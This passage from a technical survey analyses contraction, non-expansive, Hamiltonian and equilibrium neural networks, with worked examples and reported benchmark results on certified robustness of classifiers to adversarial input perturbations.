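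where φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ in the same norm.

One direction holds in any norm. If f has this form, then μ(J) = −γ + μ(Dφ) ≤ −γ + ‖Dφ‖ ≤ 0, where J and Dφ are the Jacobians of f and φ.

For the other direction, suppose that f is non-expansive. Its Jacobian entries are bounded because f is Lipschitz, so we can choose γ large enough that no diagonal entry of J is ever below −γ. Define φ(x) = f(x) + γx. The diagonal entries of Dφ are then never negative. In these two norms, ‖·‖ and μ differ only in that ‖·‖ takes the absolute value of the diagonal entries, so here they agree:

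‖Dφ‖ = μ(Dφ) = γ + μ(J) ≤ γ.

This direction fails in the Euclidean norm. The rotation f(x) = Sx, where S has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), keeps all Euclidean distances constant. But S + γI has norm √(1 + γ²), which exceeds γ for every γ.

The same step in the proof shows when a numerical solver preserves contraction. If μ(J) ≤ −c at every state and the step length h is at most 1/γ, the matrix I + hJ has a nonnegative diagonal, so its norm equals 1 + hμ(J). Each Euler step then multiplies distances by at most 1 − hc. Jafarpour and colleagues had proved the equivalent result for the iterations that compute the output of an equilibrium network. With c = 1, ten steps of 0.1 shrink distances to at most 0.35 of their initial value, and the exact flow shrinks them to at most 0.37. The numerical certificate is then no looser than the one for the differential equation, whereas the Euclidean bounds for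 the damped Hamiltonian model became looser under Euler steps.

### Training without constraints

To build a model from the theorem, Kuang and Lin let φ be an ordinary feedforward network and set γ to a computed upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. Every setting of the weights gives a non-expansive vector field, so the model can be trained by ordinary gradient descent without a penalty or projection. Adding −ρx to the vector field makes the model contract at rate ρ. To use a weighted norm ‖Wx‖, they replace φ(x) with W⁻¹φ(Wx) and train W along with the other parameters.

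By contrast, *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* derives a condition directly on the weights of dx/dt = σ(Wx + b), so training does not have to compute Jacobians. The condition guarantees contraction, but the training penalty only encourages the weights to satisfy it. The condition also requires the slope of σ to stay above a positive constant, which rules out ReLU. In the structure theorem, φ can use any Lipschitz activation because the −γx term supplies the decay.

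The Lipschitz bound is the product of the layers' norms, each of which is a largest row or column sum. For weight matrices of size d, computing it takes on the order of d² operations, about as many as running the network once. Kuang and Lin give d³ for the corresponding Euclidean product and roughly d^3.5 for the tighter semidefinite bounds. For d = 1,000, ignoring constants, the three counts are a million, a billion and about 30 billion. The gap is smaller in training, where Ehrhardt and colleagues use the power method, which also takes about d² operations per round. However, the power method approaches the true norm from below, and a certificate needs an upper bound.

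The product can greatly overestimate the Lipschitz constant of φ. If it is ten times too high, the model contracts at a rate of at least 0.9γ whether or not this suits the data. Computing the constant accurately is NP-hard in general, so Kuang and Lin try to make the product accurate. They use activations such as |s|, whose slope is 1 or −1 except at 0, so that the activation never shrinks a small change. ReLU can shrink one because its slope is 0 for negative inputs.

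The method was tested in two small experiments. In one, a flow was trained to carry the first point of each of 20 random pairs in the plane to the second by T = 1. The network had 40 hidden units, and its weights and the norm were trained together for 400 steps. The result is a plot of the fitted flow. Random destinations can lie further apart than the starting points, so there may be no non-expansive flow that fits them exactly.

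The other experiment had a known answer. Four agents with opinions x₁ to x₄ follow

dx/dt = −Dx + tanh(Ax),

where A contains the non-negative weights with which they influence one another, and the diagonal matrix D contains the row sums of A. The decay in each row exactly offsets the largest possible influence, so the system is non-expansive in the maximum norm. Kuang and Lin trained a model, also with 40 hidden units, on 100 pairs of starting and final states at T = 2 and tested it on 50 more. The learned trajectories converged to the origin, as the true ones do. Because the true system belongs to the class that the model can represent, this is a favourable test. Neither experiment includes an unconstrained network for comparison or a classifier, and Kuang and Lin themselves describe the results as preliminary.

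### Rotation and the eigenvalue cone

The theorem covers every vector field that is non-expansive in these norms, but many stable systems are not. Consider

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂, dx₂/dt = −2x₁ − x₂,

whose matrix M has rows (−1, 2) and (−2, −1). The symmetric part of M is −I, so the system contracts at rate 1 in the Euclidean norm. The difference between two trajectories rotates at 2 radians per unit of time and shrinks by the factor e^(−t).

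In the maximum norm, each row gives −1 + 2 = 1, so the logarithmic norm is +1. For example, if two trajectories differ by (1, 1), their difference changes at the rate (1, −3), so its first coordinate and the maximum-norm distance both initially grow from 1. The distance between any two trajectories can grow by a factor of at most 1.08, at about t = 0.16, and by T = 1 the largest possible factor has fallen to 0.49. The logarithmic norm gives a bound of 2.72 at T = 1 because the bound applies the initial growth rate over the whole interval. Interval flowpipes, which enclose the states in boxes, grow at the same rate as this bound.

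For this system, the Euclidean bound gives a better maximum-norm certificate. Converting it to the maximum norm multiplies it by √2, which gives √2·e^(−1) ≈ 0.52, close to the true value of 0.49. The advantage shrinks as the dimension grows. With 50 independent copies of the system, the state has 100 coordinates and the converted bound is 10·e^(−1) ≈ 3.7, while the true stretch stays at 0.49 and the logarithmic-norm bound at 2.72.

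No choice of weights rescues the maximum norm here. Changing the norm to ‖Wx‖ replaces M with P = WMW⁻¹, which has the same trace, −2, and the same determinant, 5. Let p_ij be the entries of P. If P were non-expansive in the maximum norm, its rows would satisfy p₁₁ ≤ −|p₁₂| and p₂₂ ≤ −|p₂₁|. Both diagonal entries would then be at most zero, and |p₁₂·p₂₁| ≤ p₁₁·p₂₂. Hence

determinant = p₁₁·p₂₂ − p₁₂·p₂₁ ≤ 2·p₁₁·p₂₂ ≤ 2·(trace/2)² = 2,

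where the last inequality holds because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. But the determinant is 5. Columns give the same contradiction in the sum norm.

Kuang and Lin use this argument to prove that a diagonalizable 2×2 matrix is non-expansive in some weighted maximum or sum norm if and only if each eigenvalue α + βi satisfies α ≤ 0 and |β| ≤ −α. These eigenvalues lie within 45 degrees of the negative real axis in the complex plane. The eigenvalues of M are −1 ± 2i, which lie outside this region. For weighted Euclidean norms, the condition is only α ≤ 0.

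The restriction affects the contractive Hamiltonian models. For two coordinates with ‖S‖ = 1 and energy ‖x‖²/2, their Jacobian is S − γI, which has eigenvalues −γ ± i. This system contracts in the Euclidean norm for any damping γ > 0, but it is non-expansive in a weighted maximum or sum norm only if γ ≥ 1.

The difference comes from the shapes of the norms' unit balls. A rotating disc stays inside its original outline, but the corners of a rotating square stick out unless the square shrinks fast enough. In n dimensions, the linear maps that preserve the Euclidean norm form a continuous family with n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, whereas those that preserve the maximum norm only permute coordinates and flip signs. Kuang and Lin think this is why research on non-Euclidean contraction has produced many theorems but few examples. They counted 34 theorems and one example in a recent paper on the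 subject, and two theorems and nine examples in a paper on Euclidean contraction. Mechanical systems rotate freely, so many that are stable in the energy sense do not contract in these norms.

Norms whose unit balls have more sides can handle faster rotation. Tiwari (2021), in *Linear Invariants for Linear Systems*, studies the family dx/dt = −x − ay, dy/dt = ax − y, which includes M, up to the direction of rotation, at a = 2. At a = 1, there is a four-sided region that no trajectory leaves. The region needs six sides at a = √3, and the number keeps growing with a. A regular octagon works for M. Its norm is the largest of |x₁|, |x₂|, |x₁ + x₂|/√2 and |x₁ − x₂|/√2, and M contracts in this norm at a rate of 0.17. Such a norm has the form ‖Fx‖_∞, where F has more rows than columns, so it is not one of the weighted norms in the cone theorem. *On infinity norms as Lyapunov functions* (2011) shows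 how to find F for a linear system, or for one whose matrix varies within a polytope. It constructs linear inequalities that have a solution exactly when a suitable norm exists.

Kuang and Lin leave open the exact condition in more than two dimensions. Tiwari had already proved that, for diagonalizable matrices of any size, having every eigenvalue in the cone is sufficient, extending earlier results by Bitsoris and Kiendl. He also gives examples showing that this condition is not necessary.

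## Hamiltonian and antisymmetric networks, which are stable without contracting

Contraction shrinks every difference between two states, including those that separate classes, and it also shrinks the gradients that train the model. Some researchers therefore look for dynamics that neither amplify nor erase differences, and borrow them from frictionless mechanics, where motion conserves energy. Such networks can be trained at great depth, but the property that keeps their gradients from vanishing also stops the flow from contracting.

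### The eigenvalue condition

Training uses the matrix ∂x(T)/∂x(t) to adjust the weights in use at time t. This matrix describes how a small change in the state at time t alters the final state. If its norm is close to zero, the gradient vanishes and provides almost no information about how to change the early weights. If the norm is very large, the gradient explodes and training becomes unstable. In a flow that contracts at rate 1 up to T = 10, the norm at t = 0 is at most e^(−10), or about 0.00005. Zakwan and colleagues prove that gradients cannot explode in their damped Hamiltonian model, but their bound does not rule out vanishing gradients.

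At t = 0 the matrix is the Jacobian of the whole flow map, and its largest norm over all starting states is the flow map's Lipschitz constant. Keeping this norm away from zero to help training therefore also puts a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which determines the certified radius.

Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, analyzed stability through the eigenvalues of the vector field's Jacobian. In the linear equation dx/dt = λx, a difference between two states grows if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative. If λ is imaginary, the difference rotates and keeps its size. *Stable Tensor Neural Networks for Rapid Deep Learning* (2018) states that the real parts of the eigenvalues should therefore be at most zero for stable forward propagation and about zero for stable backpropagation.

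Robustness was part of the early motivation for these networks. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (Chang et al., 2017) describes unstable forward propagation as highly sensitive to disturbances such as image noise or adversarial attacks. It treats stable forward propagation as necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation.

### Antisymmetric weights

Haber and Ruthotto's simplest design meets the eigenvalue condition without restricting the trained weights. From any square matrix K one can form A = K − Kᵀ, which is antisymmetric (another word for skew-symmetric) and so has only imaginary eigenvalues. The vector field is

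dx/dt = σ(Ax + b).

Its Jacobian is DA, where D again holds the activation slopes. If all slopes are positive, DA has the same eigenvalues as D^(1/2)·A·D^(1/2). That matrix is also antisymmetric, so the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are imaginary too.

Imaginary eigenvalues do not limit how far trajectories separate by a finite time T. For example, let A have rows (0, 10) and (−10, 0), and suppose the activation slopes are 1 and 0, as can happen with ReLU. The Jacobian then has rows (0, 10) and (0, 0). Both its eigenvalues are zero, but its symmetric part has rows (0, 5) and (5, 0), so its Euclidean logarithmic norm is 5.

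A bias of 10 on the first unit and none on the second gives

dx₁/dt = max{0, 10x₂ + 10}, dx₂/dt = max{0, −10x₁}.

One trajectory starts at (1, 0) and another at (1, 0.1). The second unit stays inactive because x₁ is positive, so x₂ never changes. By time 1 the first trajectory reaches (11, 0) and the second (12, 0.1). The distance between them grows from 0.1 to about 1, a factor of about 10. The logarithmic norm gives a bound of 148 on this factor, which is an overestimate, but an eigenvalue test would have predicted no growth.

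The problem remains when the slopes are positive. With slopes fixed at 1 and 0.01, for example, the eigenvalues are i and −i, and a difference of 1 in x₂ becomes a difference of 10 in x₁ by time 1.6. The ODE block that Huang, Yu and colleagues broke with the Carlini–Wagner attack also had an antisymmetric weight matrix.

### Why a Hamiltonian flow cannot contract

Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues (2021), in *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-vanishing Gradients by Design*, treat the antisymmetric network as one case of a larger family,

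dx/dt = S·∇H(x), with ∇H = Kᵀσ(Kx + b),

where S is a constant skew-symmetric matrix. This is the model of Zakwan and colleagues without its damping and its quadratic energy term. If A is invertible, setting K = A and S = −A⁻¹ gives back dx/dt = σ(Ax + b). Without the damping, the energy H stays constant along every trajectory as long as the weights are fixed in time.

The flow map has a further property, which holds even if K and b change with time. Take the standard case, in which the state consists of positions q and momenta p and S has the blocks (0, I) and (−I, 0). Let M be the Jacobian of the flow map up to time t, and P the Hessian of H along the trajectory. Then dM/dt = SPM. Since SᵀS = I and S² = −I, the rate of change of MᵀSM is

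MᵀPSᵀSM + MᵀSSPM = MᵀPM − MᵀPM = 0.

At time 0, M is the identity, so MᵀSM = S at all times. A matrix with this property is called symplectic.

Rearranging gives M⁻¹ = S⁻¹MᵀS. Multiplying by S or S⁻¹ does not change singular values, so M⁻¹ has the same singular values as M. The singular values of an inverse are the reciprocals of the original ones, so those of M come in pairs s and 1/s, and the largest is at least 1. If the flow shrinks small differences in one direction, it stretches them by the same factor in another.

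Galimberti and colleagues prove that the norm of ∂x(T)/∂x(t) is at least 1 for any nonzero constant S, so it cannot vanish at any depth. The same bound means that the flow map's Lipschitz constant is at least 1. It equals 1 only if every singular value of the map's Jacobian is 1 at every state, which makes the map a rigid motion that rotates, reflects or shifts the whole state space. Celledoni and colleagues derive symplectic and non-expansive networks from the same general recipe, but only rigid motions belong to both classes. In the formula for the certified radius, a Hamiltonian flow can therefore help only by increasing the margin.

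The gradient guarantee is also narrow, because it ensures only that the matrix has at least one singular value of 1 or more. If the largest is 30, another is 1/30, and a loss gradient that points in the corresponding direction shrinks 30-fold on its way back to the early weights.

The earlier inequality for the damped model's logarithmic norm gives an upper bound on the stretching. With γ = 0, c₁ = 0 and activation slopes between 0 and 1, it becomes μ₂ ≤ ‖S‖·‖K‖²/2, half of Grönwall's rate. If both norms are 1 and T = 1, the flow map's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.65, compared with 2.72 from Grönwall. Galimberti and colleagues give the bound √n·exp(√n·‖S‖·‖K‖²·T) for a state with n coordinates. For the same norms and T, this is 5.8 with two coordinates and about 220,000 with a hundred, which is too loose for a certificate. They use it only to justify penalising large K and S during training.

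### Bounded orbits that drift apart

Energy conservation can keep every trajectory bounded, but it does not keep neighbouring trajectories together. For example, if the energy in the plane is H = r⁴/4, where r is the distance from the origin, the velocity S∇H has length r³ and is perpendicular to the radius. Each state therefore circles the origin at a constant radius, at r² radians per unit of time, and the origin is Lyapunov stable.

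Two points on the same ray, at radius 1 and radius 1.1, start 0.1 apart. The outer one turns at 1.21 radians per unit of time and the inner one at 1, so the angle between them grows by 0.21 radians per unit of time. At time 15 the angle is 3.15 radians, about half a turn, and the points are on opposite sides of the origin, about 2.1 apart.

Much smaller perturbations grow by a larger factor. At radius 1, the singular values of the flow map's Jacobian at time T are those of the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2T, 1). For T = 15 they are about 30 and 1/30, and for T = 1 they are 2.41 and 0.41. The vector field's Jacobian has eigenvalues ±1.73i at every point of the circle, so the eigenvalue condition holds there. It does not predict the growth because the Jacobian changes as the state moves, and the eigenvalues at each moment do not determine the stability of a time-varying linear system.

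Hamiltonian networks can have exploding gradients, although *A unified framework for Hamiltonian deep neural networks* (2021) had concluded that their dynamics rule out both exploding and vanishing gradients. Galimberti and colleagues gave a two-dimensional counterexample, dx/dt = εS·tanh(x). All its trajectories are periodic, but the period increases with the energy. Two trajectories with slightly different energies therefore drift out of phase, however small ε is, and sensitivity to the initial state grows without limit as T increases. In the r⁴/4 example, this growth is proportional to T. Systems with more coordinates can be chaotic, like a double pendulum, and differences can then grow exponentially until they are as large as the orbits.

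Energy conservation gives two bounds that do not depend on T. First, two states that remain inside a bounded energy surface can never be further apart than its diameter. This bound does not shrink with the perturbation, so it gives no certified radius unless the whole region inside the surface belongs to one class. Second, the difference between the two states' energies stays constant. The flow therefore cannot amplify changes in the scores of a classifier that uses only the energy, but such a classifier would make the same prediction without the flow, since H(x(T)) = H(x(0)).

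### Symplectic steps

Ordinary Euler steps do not conserve energy. For the harmonic oscillator, dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q, Ehrhardt and colleagues show that each Euler step of length h multiplies the energy by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, a hundred steps multiply the energy by 2.7 and every distance by 1.64, whereas the exact flow is a rotation, which preserves both. Haber and Ruthotto compensated by adding a small decay term to the antisymmetric network.

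The symplectic Euler method changes only the order of the updates. It first moves q using the current p, and then moves p using the new q:

q′ = q + hp, p′ = p − hq′.

This step conserves q² + p² + hqp exactly, so with h = 0.1, any number of steps can stretch a distance by at most a factor of 1.05.

Galimberti and colleagues use this kind of step for their layers. In general it requires solving an implicit equation, so they restrict S and K to a block structure that separates positions from momenta, which makes each layer as easy to compute as an ordinary residual layer. The layer's Jacobian is exactly symplectic for every step length, so the lower bound of 1 holds for the deployed network as well as for the differential equation. *Universal Approximation Property of Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also requires a symplectic discretisation for its gradient guarantee.

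Ehrhardt and colleagues illustrate the benefit for training by classifying points on two intertwined spirals. A plain 12-layer network classified 51% of the test points correctly, about as well as guessing, and a plain two-layer network classified 79% correctly. A 12-layer Hamiltonian network reached 100%, but so did a 12-layer residual network without a stability constraint. Residual connections already keep gradients at a reasonable size when the initial weights are suitable, so the Hamiltonian structure adds a guarantee here but does not improve accuracy. In the MNIST tests of Zakwan and colleagues, undamped Hamiltonian networks lost much of their accuracy under random noise.

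### Energy conservation as a defence for graph networks

The fullest case for conservation as a defence concerns graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph from their own features and those of their neighbours. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, argue that Lyapunov stability alone does not make such a network robust, since a single equilibrium that attracts every state also pulls the classes together. (Kang also led the work on SODEF.)

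Their example is dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −5x₂. Suppose the classifier predicts class 1 when x₂ > x₁, and the input is (0, 1). Without the flow, an attacker has to raise x₁ by 1 to change the prediction. If the flow runs to T = 1 before classification, raising the initial x₁ by 0.018 is enough, because x₂ shrinks to 0.007 while x₁ shrinks much more slowly. Zhao and colleagues say this happens for any linear classifier if the flow runs long enough, though a boundary along the x₁-axis is an exception.

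The example also shows a weakness of contraction. The system contracts at rate 1 in the Euclidean norm and has a valid Lipschitz certificate, but the certified radius is only 0.013 because the margin shrinks faster than the perturbation.

HANG gives each node a feature vector q and a momentum vector p, which evolve according to Hamilton's equations, with a small graph network computing the energy. The state provably stays bounded if the energy tends to infinity as the state does. HANG's energy does not meet this condition because the network applies a tanh to the state, which keeps the energy below a fixed value however large the state becomes. A variant, HANG-quad, uses an energy with kinetic and potential parts, which makes the minima of the potential Lyapunov stable.

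In the main tests, the attacker cannot see the model and prepares the attack on a substitute. After training, the attacker adds nodes to the graph and chooses their links and features, but cannot alter the existing nodes. The attacker can add at most 60 nodes to Cora, a network of 2,708 documents linked by citations. The table gives accuracy in per cent on Cora under two attacks, PGD and TDGIA. TDGIA targets weak points in the graph's structure. GRAND and GraphCON are graph networks based on heat diffusion and coupled oscillators, respectively, and GCN is a standard graph network.

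| Model | Clean | PGD via a substitute | PGD with full access | TDGIA with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANG | 87.13 | 78.37 | 67.69 | 64.54 |
| HANG-quad | 79.68 | 79.05 | 78.04 | 77.35 |
| GraphCON | 86.27 | 42.81 | 42.09 | 19.01 |
| GRAND | 87.53 | 39.65 | 36.02 | 14.72 |
| GCN | 88.31 | 35.83 | 35.83 | 33.05 |

The gap between the Hamiltonian models and the others is large, and it is similar on the other three citation and co-authorship networks, but it is much less clear that energy conservation causes it. Zhao and colleagues solved the equations with three ordinary Euler steps of length 1. For a harmonic oscillator, three such steps multiply the energy by eight, so the tested models may not have come close to conserving energy. The theory also concerns perturbed starting states, whereas adding nodes changes the vector field, and a trajectory in the altered graph conserves the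 altered energy. GraphCON, which conserves a form of energy under certain conditions, did little better than GRAND.

The lower bound of 1 does not determine whether HANG shrinks the differences that reach its output layer, because that layer reads only q(T). For example, the map that sends (q, p) to (q/2, 2p) is symplectic and halves all differences in q. HANG could have learned a similar map, but its design does not require it.

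HANG-quad's results under full access resemble the signs of gradient masking in SODEF. On Citeseer, another citation network, PGD with full access left 72.21% accuracy, higher than both the 71.07% left by PGD through a substitute and the 71.85% on the clean graph. Another possibility is that the model makes little use of neighbouring nodes, so new ones hardly affect it, which would fit its lower clean accuracy on Cora. When Zhao and colleagues allowed more injected nodes and links, HANG-quad lost its robustness to PGD and one other attack, but HANG remained robust to both.

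Poisoning attacks, which change the graph before training, produced a different ranking. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs, HANG-quad had 86.89% accuracy after an attack altered 25% of the links, compared with 67.65% for GRAND and 65.80% for HANG. HANG was also less accurate than GRAND when the attack altered 10%, 15% or 20% of the links, so on that dataset conservation without Lyapunov stability gave no advantage over diffusion.

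In their Zubov-Net paper, Luo and colleagues accept the argument against plain Lyapunov stability but do not retest HANG. They describe HANG as defining attractors through its learned energy, but an exact Hamiltonian flow has no attractors. The singular values of its Jacobian come in reciprocal pairs, so they multiply to 1 and the flow preserves volume. A state perturbed slightly from a stable equilibrium of HANG-quad's equations keeps moving around it without settling there.

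## Equilibrium networks as the steady state of contracting dynamics

Trajectories of a contracting flow converge towards one another, so if the input sets the initial state, the flow erases the differences between classes. An equilibrium network avoids this by applying the input as a constant forcing term in the dynamics and taking the steady state as its output. A certificate then only has to bound how far the steady state moves when the input changes, not the trajectory leading to it.

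### From a fixed-point equation to an ODE

Equilibrium networks began as ordinary networks of unlimited depth. If every layer has the same weights and receives the input x afresh, the states follow z(k+1) = σ(Wz(k) + Ux + b). A state that further layers leave unchanged satisfies

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b),

and the output layer computes the scores Cz + c from it. For some weights W this equation has no solution, and for others it has several.

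Its solutions are the equilibria of the neural ODE

dz/dt = −z + σ(Wz + Ux + b),

because the velocity is zero exactly when the equation holds. This is the firing-rate model with decay rates of 1 and activation slopes between 0 and 1. Let μ be the maximum-norm logarithmic norm of W. By the two-matrix formula for that model, the ODE contracts if μ < 1, at a rate of at least 1 − μ when μ is positive and at least 1 when it is not.

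A contracting ODE with a fixed input has exactly one equilibrium. A trajectory and a copy of it shifted slightly in time are both solutions, so the distance between them shrinks exponentially, and so does the trajectory's speed. The trajectory therefore has finite length and converges to a point where the velocity is zero. There cannot be a second equilibrium, because the distance between two equilibria would stay constant instead of shrinking.

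One example is a single unit with dz/dt = −z + ReLU(0.5z + x). With x = 1, trajectories from z = 0 and z = 10 both settle at 2, and after 10 units of time they are 0.07 apart. With x = 1.1, every trajectory settles at 2.2. Contraction removes the effect of the starting point, but the input still determines the resting state because it acts at every moment. Making the dynamics ten times faster raises the contraction rate from 0.5 to 5 without changing either resting state.

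Since only the resting state matters, the model can use any method that finds it. Applying the layer repeatedly may fail. For example, z = ReLU(−3z + 4) has the solution 1, but repeated application from 0 alternates between 4 and 0. An Euler step of length 1/4 on the ODE reaches 1 in one step. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that such steps converge if their length is at most 1/(1 + a), where −a is the most negative diagonal entry of W, or at most 1 if W has no negative diagonal entries.

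The solver's error is also easy to check afterwards. If the ODE contracts at rate c, a state with speed s is within s/c of the resting state. At c = 0.5, a remaining speed of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.002. This bound holds however the solver reached the final state, so it avoids the difficulty with adaptive solvers, whose steps depend on the input.

### How far the resting state can move

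Let two copies of the ODE run with inputs x and x′, and let d be the maximum-norm distance between their states. If μ lies between 0 and 1, contraction reduces d at a rate of at least (1 − μ)d, while the difference in inputs increases it at a rate of at most ‖U‖·‖x − x′‖. These effects balance at

‖z − z′‖ ≤ ‖U‖/(1 − μ) × ‖x − x′‖,

where z and z′ are the resting states. The factor ‖U‖/(1 − μ) is the network's steady-state gain. With μ = 0.5 and ‖U‖ = 1, it is 2. The single unit above attains it, since its resting state moves by 0.2 when the input moves by 0.1.

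This gain replaces the factors for the input layer and the flow map in the certified radius, so the radius does not depend on the horizon T. For a margin of 2 and an output layer with a maximum-norm factor of 1, the radius is 2/(2 × 2 × 1) = 0.5.

Jafarpour and colleagues derive this bound and replace μ by zero when it is negative, because an activation with slope zero leaves only the decay term −z. This replacement is unnecessary for the resting states. The activation cannot increase the difference at the coordinate where z and z′ differ most, so the largest difference d satisfies d ≤ μd + ‖U‖·‖x − x′‖, which gives the formula for negative μ as well. With μ = −3 and ‖U‖ = 1, the bound on the gain is 1/4 instead of 1.

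Such networks can be trained without constraints by optimizing an arbitrary matrix T. Subtracting the sum of absolute values in each row of T from that row's diagonal entry, then adding γ to the diagonal, gives a weight matrix W with a logarithmic norm of at most γ. Every matrix with this property can be written this way. On MNIST, with 100 hidden units and γ = 0.95, the network reached 97.72% accuracy, compared with 97.21% for an earlier type of equilibrium network that limits the norm ‖W‖. That limit is stricter because it rules out large negative diagonal entries. Adding a penalty on the gain during training reduced the Lipschitz bound by two orders of magnitude.

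On CIFAR-10, they found their networks more robust to maximum-norm perturbations than networks that satisfy a Euclidean condition, both by certificate and under PGD attacks. However, the comparison of certificates favours their networks, because they obtained the maximum-norm bound for the Euclidean networks by multiplying a Euclidean bound by √3072, about 55, where 3,072 is the number of values in each image.

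### Monotone operator networks

The Euclidean condition came first. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, require that the Euclidean logarithmic norm of W be at most 1 − m for some m > 0. They build every weight matrix from two unconstrained matrices A and B:

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ.

The skew-symmetric part B − Bᵀ has no effect on the logarithmic norm, and −AᵀA can only lower it. Conversely, every matrix that meets the condition has this form. The name comes from the theory of monotone operators, whose methods are used to solve the equation.

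The proof that there is one solution needs no trajectories. Suppose z and z′ solve the equation for inputs x and x′, and write s = z − z′. Because the slopes of σ lie between 0 and 1, each coordinate of s has the same sign as the corresponding difference in the activation's arguments and is no larger. Therefore

‖s‖² ≤ ⟨s, Ws + U(x − x′)⟩ ≤ (1 − m)‖s‖² + ‖s‖·‖U‖·‖x − x′‖,

and so ‖s‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m)·‖x − x′‖. If x = x′, the two solutions are the same. If not, the gain is at most ‖U‖/m, which is again 2 for a logarithmic norm of 0.5 and ‖U‖ = 1. Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021), in *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, point out that such bounds do not weaken with depth, unlike those for ordinary deep networks, and use them to design networks with a limited Lipschitz constant.

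Winston and Kolter compared their networks with neural ODEs of about the same size. On CIFAR-10, with about 170,000 parameters, the best monotone network reached 74.0% accuracy, an ordinary neural ODE 55.3%, and an augmented one 58.9%. Training took 1.4 hours for the monotone network and 4.4 and 3.3 hours for the ODEs. A monotone network with a million parameters reached 89.0%, while neural ODEs of that size diverged during training. The monotone networks were not trained to be robust, and the bound alone does not make them robust, since m can be small and U is unconstrained.

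### When the trajectories do not contract

The condition μ < 1 makes the ODE contract in the maximum norm, but the Euclidean version of the condition does not guarantee contraction in any fixed norm. A counterexample is the antisymmetric matrix W from the previous section, with rows (0, 10) and (−10, 0). Its Euclidean logarithmic norm is 0, so m = 1 and the equilibrium equation always has a unique solution. With ReLU, some states activate only the first unit and others only the second. If the active unit alternates every 0.5 time units, small differences between trajectories can grow about 8.4-fold per cycle. If the ODE contracted in some fixed norm, these differences would shrink in both situations and therefore over the whole cycle, so no such norm exists.

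This contradicts a proposition of Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*. They write the ODE in terms of the activations' arguments, v = Wz + Ux + b, as dv/dt = −v + Wσ(v) + Ux + b. They state that it contracts in some weighted Euclidean norm under a condition that the matrix above satisfies. The counterexample also applies to this form of the ODE. It does not affect the bounds on the resting state, because their proof compares only solutions of the equilibrium equation.

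A Lyapunov function fills part of the gap. Let v* be the equilibrium for a fixed input, and write e = v − v* and s = σ(v) − σ(v*). Define

V = Σ_i ∫ (σ(r) − σ(v*_i)) dr + δ‖e‖², with each integral running from v*_i to v_i.

The first term changes at a rate of at most −m‖s‖², and ‖e‖² at a rate of at most −‖e‖² + ‖W‖²‖s‖². With δ = m/(2‖W‖²), V decreases everywhere except at v*, so every trajectory converges to the equilibrium, even if some first move apart.

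Lyapunov stability covers disturbances to the hidden state, such as a poor starting guess for the solver, but does not bound the effect of a changed input. In dz/dt = −z + 100x, every state converges to 100x, so (z − 100x)² is a Lyapunov function for every fixed x. However, a change of 0.01 in x moves the equilibrium by 1. An equilibrium network with a Lyapunov guarantee therefore still needs a gain bound before it has a certified radius. For inputs that vary over time, contraction offers more than a Lyapunov guarantee or a gain bound, since it also bounds the distance between trajectories that never settle to an equilibrium.

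### Setting the Lipschitz constant in advance

Revay and colleagues' main result concerns the resting state and does not depend on that proposition. They weight the hidden units differently, using a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries, and require that

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (CᵀC + ΛUUᵀΛ)/γ

have only positive eigenvalues. The network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ from input to scores. The bound from the previous argument is a special case. Choosing Λ = (‖C‖/‖U‖)I satisfies the condition for every γ above ‖U‖·‖C‖/m, and a better Λ can allow a smaller γ. As with monotone networks, the weights can be built from unconstrained matrices, so the designer chooses γ and trains normally.

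They tested this on MNIST with fully connected networks. The observed constant in the table is the largest ratio of output change to input change they found by attacking the network, so it is a lower bound on the true constant. The last column gives the error under a single-step attack with Euclidean norm up to 5.

| Network | Guaranteed constant | Observed constant | Test error | Error under attack |
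|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 239 | 2.08% | 48.75% |
| Monotone operator | not reported | 7.75 | 2.04% | 55.8% |
| γ = 5 | 5 | 2.91 | 1.81% | 46.4% |
| γ = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 2.36% | 19.4% |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 7.41% | 14.4% |

For γ of 1 or less, the observed constant is at least 86% of the guaranteed one, so the bound has little slack. The constant does not determine accuracy under attack, though, since the unconstrained network did better than the monotone one despite its much larger constant. The unconstrained network may stretch distances that much only at a few inputs, or the single-step attack may have been too weak to exploit the larger constant. On SVHN, a convolutional version with γ = 2 had an observed constant of 0.8, so the guarantee was looser. This network had a test error of 22.75%, compared with 19.5% for a monotone network.

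Havens, Araujo and colleagues show in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023) that this family also includes several ordinary layers with a known Lipschitz constant. Convex potential layers are one example, and they are Euler steps of the gradient flows in the section on Euclidean contraction.

### Tighter bounds near one input

A global gain must bound the network's steepest response to any input, although the network may be much less sensitive near a particular image. *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues, 2022) treats robustness as a reachability problem for the ODE. It combines contraction with mixed monotone systems theory, which separates the influences that push a coordinate up from those that push it down, to find a box that contains the steady states for all perturbed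 inputs.

Suppose each input coordinate lies between x̲_k and x̄_k, and write w⁺ and w⁻ for the positive and negative parts of a weight. The upper corner of the box satisfies

z̄_i = σ(w_ii·z̄_i + Σ_{j≠i}(w⁺_ij·z̄_j + w⁻_ij·z̲_j) + Σ_k(u⁺_ik·x̄_k + u⁻_ik·x̲_k) + b_i),

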